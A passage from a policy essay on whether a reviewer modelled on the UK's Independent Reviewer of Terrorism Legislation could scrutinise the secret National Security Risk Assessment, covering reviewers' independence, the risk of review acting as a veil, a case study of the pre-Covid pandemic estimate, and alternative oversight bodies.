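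With these routes so uncertain, a reviewer of the NSRA would have a greater need than the terrorism Reviewer for a duty on the government to reply. The deadline should run from the day the reviewer delivers the report, since otherwise ministers could gain time by delaying publication. Three months might be reasonable, because the Treasury replied to Anderson in weeks but a reply on the NSRA would need contributions from several departments.

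A deadline alone could produce more letters like the one on state threats. Parliament could therefore require ministers either to accept each recommendation and say which department will act on it and by when, or to reject it and explain why. For recommendations in a classified annex, ministers could send the same information privately, and the reviewer could publish how many they had answered on time. Ministers could still decline to spend money on a risk, but they would have to take formal responsibility for that decision.

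## Independence and the danger that review shields what it reviews

A duty to reply would give a reviewer's conclusions more force, so it would matter more whether they were the reviewer's own. Ministers can pressure a reviewer because they control the appointment. Even without that pressure, a reviewer may come to think like the security officials he or she meets every week. Because much of the evidence is secret, the public may be unable to tell whether either has happened.

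### Appointment and reappointment

Anderson did not apply for the job. Three Home Office officials told his clerks that they wanted legal advice, then offered him the post once they were in his conference room. He later called this method "intriguing, if indefensible", but it produced someone with no connection to the Home Secretary. At the time he was representing an alleged former associate of Osama bin Laden against an asset freeze that the British government had insisted on, and he gave up the client when he took the job.

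In 2013 the government reclassified the post as a public appointment. A panel now runs an open competition and draws up a list of suitable candidates, from which ministers choose. The Home Office's *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation Recruitment Information Pack* (2026) listed a director general of the department's Homeland Security Group as chair of the latest panel, a deputy director from the same group as a member, and Sir Peter Gross as the independent member. Two of the three named members deciding who was fit to review the laws were therefore officials who work on those laws.

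Rupert Jones won the competition, and the Home Office announced his appointment a week before he started work on 23 November 2026. Jones is a former judge who also heard complaints against the intelligence agencies as a member of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Nothing in his background suggests that officials wanted someone compliant, but a selection panel with a majority from outside the Home Office would have been easier to defend.

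Reappointment may give ministers more leverage than the initial appointment, because by then they know what the Reviewer writes. Anderson noted in 2014 that the government alone decided whether to reappoint, subject to a ten-year limit on tenure. Under the 2026 terms, the Reviewer serves for at least three years and can continue if the annual appraisals are satisfactory and ministers agree. The post pays £202,800 a year for about 156 days' work, so a Reviewer might well want to keep it.

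There is little sign that ministers have punished criticism. They renewed Anderson's appointment in February 2014, two years after he had complained publicly about their briefings on secret evidence. Hall's second term ran from May 2022 to May 2025 (government notice, *Reappointment of Jonathan Hall QC as Independent Reviewer*, 2022). In November 2024, the government published a report in which Hall criticised several terrorism laws. The next day, *Terrorism legislation 'inadequate' for those travelling abroad, says Independent Reviewer* (Jacques, 2024) reported that his appointment would run for another 18 months, to November 2026. These renewals are reassuring, but they do not show whether either man left something out of a report to protect his chances of reappointment.

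Ministers can also weaken review by leaving the post empty. Hill left in October 2018 to become Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service in England and Wales. The University of Birmingham's *Job Vacancy* pointed out that, for the first time since 1984, nobody would be reviewing terrorism laws, even though a new counter-terrorism Bill was going through Parliament. The government did not appoint Hall until the following May. During the gap, the Home Secretary stripped Shamima Begum, who had joined Islamic State in Syria as a schoolgirl, of her British citizenship. *New terror watchdog appointed after six-month vacancy* (Lander, 2019) reported that critics were worried about the lack of oversight.

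### Close contact with the people under review

In a lecture to barristers, published as *National Security and Judicial Review* (2024), Hall called himself "an informed outsider, or perhaps an ill-informed insider". He was joking, but the job does require someone who is partly an outsider and partly an insider. The Home Office's person specification for 2026 asked for someone "tenacious and robust" who could also build "mutually supportive relationships".

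The Reviewer's room is in the part of the Home Office responsible for counter-terrorism, according to the Reviewer's *About me* page. Anderson valued the location because he could talk informally with civil servants, and ideas they liked could spread through the government. Officials' ideas could presumably spread to the Reviewer in the same way.

Anderson noticed something like this in himself. In the 2013 debate on port powers, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a higher threshold of suspicion than he did for the more intrusive uses, and he thought his time watching officers at work might explain the difference. He may have learned something about ports that the MPs and peers did not know, or he may have absorbed the officers' point of view. It would be hard for anyone, including Anderson, to separate the two.

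Reviewers have relied on outside work as their main protection. Anderson opposed making the post full-time because he thought continuing to work in an independent profession was the surest defence against the strong pressures of the job. Hall argued similarly in Counsel's *To review or monitor terror laws*, and described the Reviewer as "beholden to no one". He thought arguing cases in court kept a Reviewer humble and sceptical, and that a barrister's independent status was a reminder to remain an outsider.

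A barrister with many clients can risk annoying one government department. That protection is weaker if much of the barrister's other work also comes from the government, and Hall said in his 2024 lecture that he used to do national security work as a barrister. It may also weaken as the reviewer's job grows, since three days a week leaves only two for other work. The Home Office's announcement of Jones's appointment does not mention a continuing legal practice, so he may need another source of independence.

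### How approval can become a veil

In a 2011 case, a traveller whom police had stopped at a port asked the High Court for permission to challenge the power they had used. Mr Justice Collins refused, reasoning that the power or its predecessor had existed since 1974 and that Lord Carlile's annual reports had confirmed that it was effective and necessary. He concluded that the traveller had no arguable case, so the court never held a full hearing.

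Anderson used this judgment to explain the main danger of his own office. Review can work as a searchlight, he wrote, but it can also "operate as a veil", protecting terrorism powers from other kinds of scrutiny. When the Reviewer has read the secret files and approves of a power, people who cannot read them defer to the Reviewer, and the power gets less examination than it would have had without a Reviewer. Those people also accept any mistake the Reviewer has made, which they might otherwise have caught. Courts later took challenges to port powers much more seriously.

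Ministers have used reviewers' approval in the same way. In 1987 Lord Colville recommended ending exclusion orders, which kept terrorism suspects out of Great Britain or Northern Ireland without a trial, but each year he still recommended renewing the whole Act. When Tony Blair, then in opposition, cited Colville's objection in March 1993, the Home Secretary, Kenneth Clarke, replied that Colville supported renewal "in full" (Hansard, 1993). Blair read out a line from Colville's latest report, in which Colville wrote that his views on exclusion were well known. Clarke advised Blair to stop citing him. Colville's support for renewing the whole Act had allowed Clarke to answer Colville's criticism of part of it.

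A year later Blair asked for a full independent review by a senior figure whom both parties could accept. Hansard (1994) records that Michael Howard, Clarke's successor, refused, calling the Act "just about the most reviewed legislation on the statute book". Howard also defended the Home Secretary's power to extend a suspect's detention to seven days without going to a judge. The European Court had held that detention beyond four days without a judge breached the human rights convention, and the UK had opted out of that requirement. Howard argued partly that an independent reviewer examined these decisions every year. He also argued that judges could not properly decide on intelligence that the defence was unable to see, and three earlier reviewers had taken the same view.

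The Reviewer can resist this use of the office by supporting other safeguards. Hall said in his 2024 lecture that oversight by judges was one of the key protections against exceptional security laws, and that he might publicly call for it when the government proposed new laws of this kind.

### What the reviewers' records suggest

Critics have long compared reviewers by temperament. In March 1994 the legal scholar Conor Gearty praised Colville's "nagging concern for civil liberties" and contrasted it with the uncritical approach of his successor, John Rowe. Rowe had published only one annual report by then, in which he supported keeping the Act and was satisfied, after full access to the records, that officials had used its powers with great care.

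Rowe's later conduct makes him harder to dismiss. When a new Home Secretary was inclined to let exclusion orders lapse, Rowe continued to describe them as useful, which Anderson took as a sign of integrity. Rowe was evidently willing to disagree with a minister, though here he did so in favour of a strong power. A reviewer can be independent of ministers and still be closer to the security agencies' view than many people would like.

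Carlile attracted more criticism than either of them. He gave qualified support to the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects whom the government could not deport, which the House of Lords, then the highest court, later declared incompatible with human rights. He gave similar support to letting police question suspects for up to 90 days, which Parliament rejected. He also argued publicly for longer detention. Prospect's *A justified campaign*, a reply to him, complained that he had dismissed research by the campaign group Liberty as "mere campaigning zeal". Worthington, in *Lord Carlile, Discredited Advocate of Control Orders, Presents Flawed Alternative*, noted that Carlile's reports concluded every year that control orders were still necessary, and suggested that closeness to secret work had made him somewhat less objective.

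Suspicion of Carlile continued after he left office. In 2019 the government appointed him to lead a separate review of Prevent, its programme to stop people being drawn into terrorism. Liberty's *Appointment of 'biased' Prevent reviewer beggars belief* (2019) objected that he had publicly admitted bias in the programme's favour.

But Carlile did not always side with the government. In 2005 The Independent reported his "real concern" about the detention of nine men awaiting deportation, and his warning that a proposed offence of terrorist training might criminalise undercover journalists. He criticised police for overusing their power to stop and search people without suspicion. He had also read the secret files when he recommended the two-year limit on control orders, so he knew what some of the people he wanted to release might do. Anderson believed that the authorities often listened to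 Carlile's criticisms because they trusted him. But police reduced their use of the stop and search power too late to prevent the European Court from ruling against it.

Anderson and Hall have both taken positions that ministers resisted. Anderson argued that judges should control secret hearings, which the government accepted only after losing votes in Parliament. The government rejected Hall's call to suspend new restrictions on suspects until they could get legal aid. Other criticisms are weaker evidence of independence. Most of the proposals Jacques described from Hall's 2024 report would have given the authorities more power, including a new offence of travelling abroad to join terrorists. Hall also wanted to abolish a power to examine people at the Irish land border, but police had never used it.

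Hall has faced accusations of political bias too. In *The UK's Terror Watchdog Wanted to Ban Palestine Demos*, the journalist Owen Jones (2026) questioned Hall's impartiality, citing his call for a ban on pro-Palestinian demonstrations and his defence of the ban on the group Palestine Action. Hall may have reached these views himself, and they are not evidence that ministers or agencies influenced him. However, a Reviewer who takes sides in a bitter public dispute gives people on the other side less reason to trust conclusions they cannot check.

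In *Accountability and Review in the Counter-Terrorist State*, Blackbourn, de Londras and Morgan (2019) looked beyond individual reviewers and found that the government controls when many reviews happen, what they cover, who carries them out and what happens to the results. They warned that governments can use review cynically, by accepting, ignoring or publishing reports only when it suits them. They still thought review was quite effective at holding the state to account.

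They also found that governments tend to ignore reviews that call for wholesale change or challenge basic assumptions. This gives even an independent reviewer a reason to recommend only modest changes. A reviewer of the NSRA might spend years correcting individual scores and never ask whether officials should rely on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. Blackbourn and colleagues recommended giving reviewers an explicit mandate to ask fundamental questions.

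Some reviewers with access to secrets, including the Independent Reviewer, seek out people affected by terrorism laws. Blackbourn and colleagues found that this depends largely on the individual reviewer's attitude. Parliament could require a reviewer of the NSRA to consult local emergency planners and outside scientists, who may know about weaknesses missing from the official papers.

### Whether the danger is greater for risk assessments

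If a Reviewer wrongly approves of a police power, the people affected by the power can complain or go to court, as travellers did over port powers after the 2011 judgment. While Anderson was Reviewer, a federation of student Islamic societies also used freedom of information requests to get details about those powers.

A mistaken assurance about an extreme risk could survive much longer. Suppose officials put the chance of a disaster at 0.5% over five years, the reviewer agrees, and the true chance is 5%. The estimate is ten times too low, but there is still a 95% chance that five years will pass without the disaster. By then the reviewer may have left with an apparently excellent record. Even if the disaster happened, officials could say that their estimate was right and an unlikely event had occurred.

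The danger is greatest for the secret parts of the NSRA, where the case for a reviewer with cleared access is also strongest. Outside experts could contradict a complacent conclusion about space weather, but hardly anyone could contradict one about secret defences against a biological attack.

On the other hand, a reviewer of the NSRA would have less existing scrutiny to block. Courts could examine port powers, and the Reviewer's approval helped persuade one of them not to. No court routinely examines the secret parts of the NSRA, so a flawed reviewer might still be better than none. The reviewer would do harm if ministers used the review as a reason to refuse other requests. They might tell a select committee that it did not need to read the Secret version because an independent person had already done so, much as Howard answered Blair. The Treasury might also cite a favourable review when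 refusing money for spare transformers.

It could also be harder to find a reviewer whose income is independent. Barristers can take work from many clients, but an expert on infectious disease or the electricity network may depend on government grants or on contracts with the companies whose preparations they would be judging. A non-renewable term of five or six years would at least remove the temptation to please ministers to win reappointment.

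### Signs that a reviewer has grown too close

Outsiders have few ways to see what might have influenced the Reviewer's reports. Applicants in 2026 had to declare possible conflicts of interest to the appointment panel, but the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the Reviewer, so nobody can use it to demand his diary or letters to officials. A reviewer of the NSRA could publish a register of other paid work, gifts and meetings. This would reveal an obvious conflict of interest, but not a gradual change in the reviewer's outlook.

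Readers would learn more from patterns in the reports. Each pattern in the table could have an innocent explanation, so the last column lists information that would help readers judge whether it does.

| Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation | What would help readers judge |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer disputes fewer scores each year | Officials have become better at scoring | A successor re-examines some of the same entries |
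| Most recommendations suit the departments | The departments are right | A count of recommendations that would cost departments money or authority |
| The reviewer never complains about access | Officials provided everything | The number of requests, refusals and long delays |
| The reviewer approves of the whole assessment | It is sound | A list of the kinds of risk examined that year and those left out |

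The list of what the reviewer examined would also make approval harder to misuse. If a report covered 30 entries but none on biological attacks, a minister could not honestly cite it as support for the biological scores. The reviewer could go further and refuse to give a verdict on the NSRA as a whole, which would prevent the kind of argument Clarke based on Colville's support for renewal.

A change of reviewer may be the best test, because the new person can read the same files without having to defend earlier conclusions. Carlile had endorsed port powers in his reports for years before Anderson took over and began pressing for a review of those powers. When Hall left, he said it was time for "a fresh pair of eyes". A new reviewer of the NSRA could spend part of the first year re-examining a random sample of the predecessor's secret conclusions, then publish how many he or she would have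 decided differently. A panel in place of a single reviewer would allow such comparisons every year, but only if its members published their disagreements.

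## Whether a method for reviewing laws can review risk assessments

A new reviewer could catch a predecessor's mistakes only if reviewers can judge a risk assessment in the first place. Their ability to do so is one of four premises in the argument for giving the NSRA its own version of the Reviewer:

1. Some of the evidence about extreme risks has to stay secret.
2. Challenge from outside the government improves risk assessments.
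3. An outsider with cleared access can provide that challenge.
4. If the outsider publishes conclusions, Parliament can act on them.

Few people would dispute that some evidence has to stay secret. Even David Blagden, an international security lecturer at the University of Exeter who has criticised the NSRA at length, agreed in the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) that the government should not publish ways to hack a nuclear power station. He attributed other omissions to a less respectable motive, avoiding the political consequences of naming a powerful state in a public document. The 2010 assessment named no hostile countries, and the 2015 version treated China simply as a commercial partner, although parts of the government knew better.

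Outside challenge may also help. Roger Hargreaves, whose unit ran the NSRA, had told the Lords committee that other governments regarded the assessment as a gold standard. Lord Arbuthnot, the committee's chair, recalled this in a 2023 debate (reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament) and argued that the risk of complacency would remain without independent challenge. However, outsiders can share officials' mistakes. A committee of scientific advisers endorsed an official estimate that a new infectious disease would kill at most 200 people in the UK, and Covid-19 killed about a thousand times as many.

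Parliament's ability to act depends partly on prompt publication and proper replies from ministers, but also on money. Arbuthnot imagined someone asking the Chancellor to take funds from schools and hospitals to prepare for a disaster that might not happen for 20 years, and predicted "a dusty answer".

The most doubtful premise is that a security-cleared outsider can challenge the assessments. Every Reviewer since 2001 has been a barrister or a former judge, and their main job has been to review laws. A lawyer could understand the NSRA's entry on solar storms without being able to tell whether its numbers were right.

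### How a risk estimate differs from a police power

The Reviewer can compare what officials have already done with the wording of an Act. He draws on police records of arrests and searches, travellers' complaints about them, and judges' rulings on whether they were lawful. In six of the nine recommendations in his report on 2024, Hall asks officials to collect, analyse or publish records of this kind, for example on how often police examine the same traveller more than once in a year.

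An NSRA entry often comes with no incidents or complaints for a reviewer to examine, and no Act defines when a score is too low. The reviewer would instead have to assess reasoning about viruses, transformers or floods, and finding a flaw in it would often take an epidemiologist, an engineer or a modeller.

Arbuthnot complained that the government had changed its estimate for a solar storm like the Carrington Event of 1859 from one in 100 years to one in 200 because there had not been one for more than a century. He called this "an odd approach to probability". A lawyer could find out who made the change and what reason they gave, but judging the reason takes some statistics. If such storms arrive at random, the chance of going 150 years without one is about 22% if they average one a century, and about 47% if they average one every 200 years. The long gap is therefore some evidence, but not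 much, that the storms are rarer than officials had thought. Arbuthnot's complaint was a little unfair to the officials, though a reviewer would have been too generous in accepting their explanation.

Lawyers can also make mistakes with simpler numbers. Hall's report on 2024 says that police in Northern Ireland, using port powers, examined 50 travellers who described themselves as white and detained 13 of them. They examined 27 people in the "Other" category and detained 26. Hall wrote that people in the "Other" category were twice as likely to be detained, but they were nearly four times as likely, since police detained 96% of them and 26% of the white travellers. He seems to have compared the numbers detained without accounting for how many people police examined in each group.

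The slip did no harm, because the correct figures strengthen his recommendation that police explain the difference. He also printed the table, so any reader can redo the sum, which nobody outside government could do if the sum were in a classified annex.

Even a reviewer who got all the numbers right would have no agreed level of acceptable risk to judge them against. Simon Harwood, director of defence and security at Cranfield University, told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that national risk registers differ partly because governments have different appetites for risk. If a reviewer declared that a 2% chance of a month-long power failure was too high, that would be a political opinion, and a minister could reasonably disagree.

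This difference is smaller than it looks, because terrorism powers raise political questions too. A reviewer of the NSRA could follow Anderson's approach to bulk powers by judging only the evidence for a score and leaving ministers to decide what to spend. The government's published method could also provide some of the standards for review that an Act provides for the terrorism Reviewer. Officials have committed to scoring bands, confidence ratings and a scenario that is both severe and plausible, and a reviewer could check whether each entry met those commitments.

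A reviewer may have less to check for some risks than for others. Suzanne Raine, a Cambridge lecturer, told the Lords committee in 2021 that terrorism had dedicated analysts who received all the government's information and, when the threat changed, issued formal warnings that somebody had to act on. For many other national security risks, she could find no such system, only officials writing papers and sending them to each other. The terrorism Reviewer has therefore been reviewing one of the best-organised parts of the government's work on risk.

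### Hall's reviews of how officials handle danger

The Reviewer's work has gone beyond laws. Three times since 2020, ministers have asked Hall for a special report after a violent attack, and each time he had to consider how officials judge or manage dangerous people.

The first request came in January 2020, two months after Usman Khan, a released terrorist offender, killed two people at Fishmongers' Hall. Ministers wanted to know whether police, prisons and probation could manage such offenders better. Hall visited teams around England and Wales, talked to their staff and sat in on their meetings. In *Terrorist Risk Offenders*, Hall (2020) stressed that he was "not an inspectorate" and could not compare the performance of different teams. He also did not consider the circumstances that led up to the attack, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review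 of Supervision of Terrorism and Terrorism-risk Offenders* (2020).

Hall found that they relied heavily on a form called ERG 22+. A psychologist or probation officer uses it to look for 22 factors, such as a sense of grievance or contact with extremists, that might affect how dangerous an offender is. The form can suggest how to manage someone, but it does not estimate how likely they are to attack. Hall had no better formula to offer, but he recommended calling the form a "risk factor assessment" so that staff would be less likely to treat it as a prediction. Another tool, OASys, included a score for predicting reconviction, but it did not work for terrorists, partly because there had been too few terrorist offences to learn from. Anyone estimating an extreme risk also has too few past cases to learn from.

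Hall also noticed that some assessments played down the offender's crime or accepted his denials, even though a court had convicted him. The assessors would not normally see secret intelligence, so they might count a close family as a good influence without knowing that a relative was dangerous too. Detailed profiles of some offenders existed, but the people managing those offenders had not received them. The BBC's *Series of failings in terror supervision condemned* reported his complaint that staff spent their meetings exchanging information instead of actively managing offenders, with one case taking two hours to discuss.

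To make these findings, Hall needed permission to read the files and attend the meetings, and enough persistence to ask what each document was for, but not a degree in psychology. The problem was not always a lack of expert judgment. In a speech published by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2022), he recalled that a prison psychologist had recognised Khan as seriously dangerous.

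The government acted on much of this. *Supervision of terrorists reinforced with new powers and closer collaboration* (2020) announced new police search powers, twice as many specialist probation officers and better sharing of intelligence. But Ian Acheson, whose 2016 review had led the prison service to set up special units for extremists, wrote in the Spectator that Hall had missed a golden opportunity to overhaul a broken system.

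The second request followed the murder of three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (Hall, 2025) dealt mainly with a legal question. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, violence counts as terrorism only if the attacker wants to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and prosecutors had no evidence that the Southport attacker did. Hall advised against widening the definition but proposed a separate offence of preparing to kill two or more people. Ministers accepted his advice on the definition the same day (Parallel Parliament, 2025) and later accepted the need for the new offence.

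His comments on risk were more tentative. After talking to MI5 and counter-terrorism police, he accepted that the internet was producing a new group of people obsessed with violence, only some of them terrorists. He asked who would "own" the risk from people counter-terrorism police did not manage. His instinct was that they needed a specialised police response, but he did not recommend one, because intuition was "not a sensible guide to recommending organisational change". He did not examine how officials had dealt with the attacker before the murders. The Home Secretary gave that job to Anderson, by then the interim commissioner for the Prevent programme (Cooper, 2025, *Publication of Lord Anderson's report*). The Southport report is therefore weak evidence that a lawyer can judge official estimates of danger, though it shows that this one recognised the limits of his knowledge.

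Hall's *Independent Review of Separation Centres*, published in February 2026, is stronger evidence. Separation centres are small prison units that keep terrorists and other radicalising prisoners away from everyone else. In April 2025 Hashem Abedi, one of the men responsible for the Manchester Arena bombing, attacked three officers in the centre at Frankland prison. It was the third attack on staff since the centres opened in 2017, though they had held only 26 prisoners. Hall (2025) concluded that the risk of violence to staff was "underappreciated".

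He found that as many as 20 people met every three months to consider whether a prisoner should stay in a centre. But when officials completed the paperwork for Abedi's review in May 2025, they did not consider his attack on the three officers the month before, because it fell outside the timetable for submitting information. A reviewer of the NSRA could look for the same fault by asking what officials had learned about a risk since they last scored it.

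Staff also talked to Hall, and more than once he got the impression that they were discussing risks with him in a way they had been unable to with anyone else, which he called "an unwelcome surprise". He recommended giving them regular access to an outside expert, because spending so long with the same prisoners dulled their sense of danger. Officials who have worked on the same risk for years might have a similar problem.

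He was more careful about questions outside his expertise. When someone suggested that prisoners who believed in a glorious afterlife would have nothing to lose by attacking staff, he accepted the prison psychologists' advice not to generalise. He also hesitated to compare assault rates in the centres with those elsewhere, because the numbers were so small. He started from an unpublished internal review of the attack, so the public cannot check that part of his evidence. In Parallel Parliament's *Separation Centres Review Debate* (2026), a minister thanked him for his 13 recommendations and agreed that the system had to improve.

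These reviews were somewhat like the work an NSRA reviewer would do, but Hall had advantages that the NSRA often would not offer. Someone had already been hurt, so ministers wanted answers. The reviews also concerned actual dangerous people, who had criminal records and case files and whom staff met every day, while an official estimating the effects of a month-long power failure has no such records to draw on.

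In his report on 2024, Hall wrote that courts now question only lightly the facts behind the government's assessments of national security risk. He thought there were "outstanding questions" about how far the factual assumptions behind decisions, such as whether a person is a risk, should be shielded from challenge. He was writing about judges and individual suspects, and he did not suggest that a reviewer should take over from the judges. But the concern applies at least as strongly to the NSRA, because judges hardly ever see it.

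### The estimate of deaths from a new disease

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) estimated that an outbreak of a new infectious disease could kill up to 100 people. Arbuthnot told the Lords in 2023 that about 211,000 people had since died.

The estimate came from an assessment that the public could not read at the time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has disclosed an undated entry by the Department of Health, which cites research from 2014. Officials based their scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected more than 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 before health services contained it. They expected returning travellers to infect their families, other close contacts and some hospital staff. They estimated that about 2,000 people in the UK would fall ill and up to 10% of them would die, a maximum of 200 deaths.

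The mistake was the figure of 2,000 cases, which made sense only if doctors could contain the new disease as they had contained SARS. The fatality rate was not the problem, since Covid-19 killed a much smaller share of the people it infected.

The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, a group of scientists who advise the government, endorsed the figures and the assumptions behind them. It also suggested that officials consider other kinds of disease, but these spread through food or through animals such as mosquitoes, and none was a disease like SARS that escaped containment.

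*Emerging Infectious Disease* (2024), a later entry published by the Inquiry, includes data up to June 2017. By then officials were relying mainly on MERS, a different coronavirus that caused an outbreak in South Korea in 2015. They still forecast 200 deaths and 2,000 people falling ill. They put deaths and illnesses among foreigners overseas at 8,774, a number that seems to have come from SARS.

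Officials recorded doubts about all this, but the doubts did not change the estimate. They rated their confidence in the impact of the disease as low, and noted "significant uncertainty" about how often a new infection might become able to spread between people. In another text on the same scenario, disclosed by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they acknowledged that a new airborne disease could keep spreading from person to person.

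It is unclear why the public figure was half the restricted one. The government's introduction to an earlier edition, *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2015), called the register "the unclassified version" of the classified assessment, so a reader would expect the numbers to agree.

A lawyer with access to these documents would have had many questions to ask. The table lists some of them and who could have judged the answers.

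| Question | What the files suggest | Who could judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who challenged the estimate? | A scientific committee endorsed it | A lawyer, using the committee's minutes and interviews |
| Did anyone consider what would happen if containment failed? | Officials thought wider spread possible but kept the figure of 200 | A lawyer |
| Why did the figure stay the same when MERS replaced SARS? | No obvious reason | A lawyer could spot the problem; a scientist would have to assess any explanation |
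| Why did the public register contain a lower figure? | No obvious reason | A lawyer |
| Could a new coronavirus spread widely before doctors noticed? | Officials were very uncertain | A virologist or epidemiologist |
| How many people might then die? | Far more than 200, but the number depends on the disease | An epidemiologist who models outbreaks |

Barristers are used to questioning experts who know more than they do. A good one might have asked the committee what would have to be true for the estimate to be a hundred times too low. The scientists would probably have answered that the disease would have to escape containment, and the barrister could then have asked how sure they were that it would not. But in court a barrister usually has an expert on their own side to suggest questions and offer a rival figure, and a reviewer working alone would not have that help.

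The lawyer's questions could have shown that the figure of 200 deaths was for an outbreak that doctors controlled, and that officials had little confidence in the figure. The questions could not have produced the right number, but MPs could have understood both points without training in epidemiology.

This looks easier in hindsight than it would have been. A reviewer in 2017 would have had dozens of other entries to read, and might have had good reason to move on from one that the committee had endorsed to one that no scientist had checked. The reviewer might also have shared the government's assumption that its influenza plans would cover other diseases. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 register now lists a pandemic caused by an unknown "disease X" first among the six risks it highlights.

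### What a reviewer without scientific training could do

A lawyer could audit how officials reached a score. For each entry, the reviewer would ask who wrote it, who challenged it, when officials last updated the evidence, and whether their stated doubts affected the score. The reviewer could answer most of these questions from documents. The audit would catch an estimate that officials kept after the evidence no longer supported it, as apparently happened with the 200 deaths, but not a mistake in an assessment that they had prepared carefully and documented well.

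A lawyer would also be well suited to checking whether officials listened to dissent. Prison staff confided in Hall, which suggests that some people will tell an outsider what they have not told their managers. A reviewer of the NSRA could interview scientific advisers and members of expert panels in private, ask what they had disagreed with, and find out what became of their objections. If nobody had objected, the reviewer would need to find out what questions officials had asked, because a panel asked to check whether officials have applied the lessons of SARS correctly may never discuss whether the next disease will be like SARS.

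A scientific disagreement would be harder to review. If two epidemiologists estimated 200 and 200,000 deaths, a lawyer could confirm that officials had heard both but could not say which estimate was better, so the reviewer would need scientific help. In 2020 Hall had help from a barrister, a Home Office official and three specialists, who were probation officers working with terrorist offenders. But the probation officers came from one of the services he was reviewing. A reviewer who borrowed epidemiologists from the health department to check its own figures would gain expertise but lose some independence, so it would be safer to find them elsewhere.

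The reviewer could also test whether secrecy was necessary, much as lawyers do when they argue over whether a court should see a sensitive document. Officials would have to identify the harm that publishing a particular passage would cause. They could justify withholding a passage that would help someone attack a power station, and may sometimes be able to justify withholding one that would annoy a foreign government, but not one that would merely show they weren't confident in their estimate.

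Officials probably could not have identified any harm in publishing the method behind the pandemic estimate, since an explanation of how they had counted deaths from SARS would hardly have helped anyone start an outbreak. If a reviewer had persuaded them to publish it, along with their low confidence in the result, virologists and epidemiologists outside the government could have asked the questions that a lawyer could not. These experts might still have missed the mistake or failed to persuade officials, but they would have known that the estimate depended on the disease being contained, and could have argued about whether that was likely.

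## Other ways to scrutinise secret risk assessments

A single reviewer modelled on the Independent Reviewer could read secret material and publish conclusions, but would often need scientific help and would have no legal power to make ministers reply. Other designs have more expertise or are better at getting replies, but most have less access to secret material or less control over what they publish.

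### An open committee of experts

Oliver Letwin, who was the minister responsible for resilience for several years, proposed a national resilience Act modelled on the Climate Change Act, with a national resilience committee modelled on the Climate Change Committee. He thought that without something of this kind to focus ministers' attention, Britain would stay "singularly ill-prepared". His proposal appeared in a piece for the National Preparedness Commission, which promotes better planning for emergencies. The commission's chair, Lord Harris, read it out to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2023, in the evidence session published as *UK Resilience* (2023).

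Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who had served on the Lords committee on extreme risks, had raised the same idea two months earlier. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), he asked whether the government had considered an independent expert body, set up by statute, to scrutinise its approach to resilience and report to Parliament. Ministers had just promised Parliament an annual statement on resilience, and Browne thought such a body would help members question it.

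His speech also mentioned that, shortly before Covid-19 reached Britain, the government had quietly disbanded the ministerial committee on threats and hazards, which it later brought back. This is a good argument for using statute, although he did not make the connection, because ministers could not so easily abolish a body that Parliament had created. The minister replied that the government had chosen not to set up a new body but was acting on the "spirit" of the Lords committee's recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament.

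A climate-style committee would have much more expertise than a single reviewer. It could include an epidemiologist, an engineer and a statistician, with staff to check their calculations. If Parliament copied the climate legislation, ministers would have to respond to the committee's reports by a fixed date.

The Climate Change Committee's standard would be harder to copy, because no single number measures resilience. The committee recommends each carbon budget as a number, so anyone can see whether ministers adopted it. NATO's seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness might partly serve as a standard for resilience, since the UK signed up to them in 2016. Harris suggested another approach in a July 2026 debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, calling for a legal duty on departments, councils and large businesses to build their resilience, with an independent body "a bit like the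 Climate Change Committee" to monitor their progress.

An open committee's limited access to secrets may matter less than it seems. Paddy McGuinness, deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) that only "quite a small portion" of useful data was too sensitive to distribute. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, said at the same hearing that Cabinet Office analysts already turn raw intelligence into assessments that more people can read. She thought people could understand the problem they had to solve without seeing the raw material.

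Officials could therefore write a less sensitive version of each secret entry for the committee. But only someone with clearance could compare the two versions, so the committee could not tell whether the one it received was fair. An official with a weak estimate to defend might leave out the weakest part, and Neville-Jones herself complained that the government keeps information to itself.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry's proposed body

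In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body for civil emergencies. It would advise the UK government and the devolved administrations on their planning, assess how well prepared they were, and recommend which capabilities they needed to build up. The Inquiry wanted it to start work within a year, without waiting for legislation.

The Lords committee on extreme risks proposed a similar body in 2021. Its Office for Preparedness and Resilience would have set standards, analysed the country's preparedness and carried out audits, according to the news service Wired-Gov. But a Government Chief Risk Officer would have run it, so it might have been less independent than the body the Inquiry wanted.

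Ministers have instead kept the lead departments in charge of their own risks. Two years after the Inquiry's report, Harris was still calling for an independent body. That month, the security minister, Angela Eagle, told the National Resilience Committee (2026) that the structure was "reasonably sound", though she was open to changing it. She argued that a separate emergency organisation would have to prepare for everything without the departments' specialist knowledge. Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office warned that officials might treat resilience as a separate task if the government created a separate system for it.

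Neither argument rules out an outside check on the plans, because departments would still be responsible for their risks. Ed de Minckwitz, who worked on the government's 2022 resilience framework as a chief of staff in the Cabinet Office, supported the lead-department system. But he told the National Resilience Committee that departments could not be left to "mark their own homework", and he wanted the Cabinet Office to test their assumptions regularly. That would help, but the Cabinet Office coordinates the NSRA, so it would partly be checking its own work.

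The Inquiry's body would have a wider job than a reviewer of the NSRA, because it would examine whether the country was ready as well as whether officials had described the danger correctly. In the July 2026 debate, Baroness Wheatcroft said that, in her experience of business, people tend to think they have dealt with a risk once it is on a register. A reviewer who looked only at the NSRA could make the same mistake by approving a well-reasoned score for a solar storm even though nobody had bought spare transformers.

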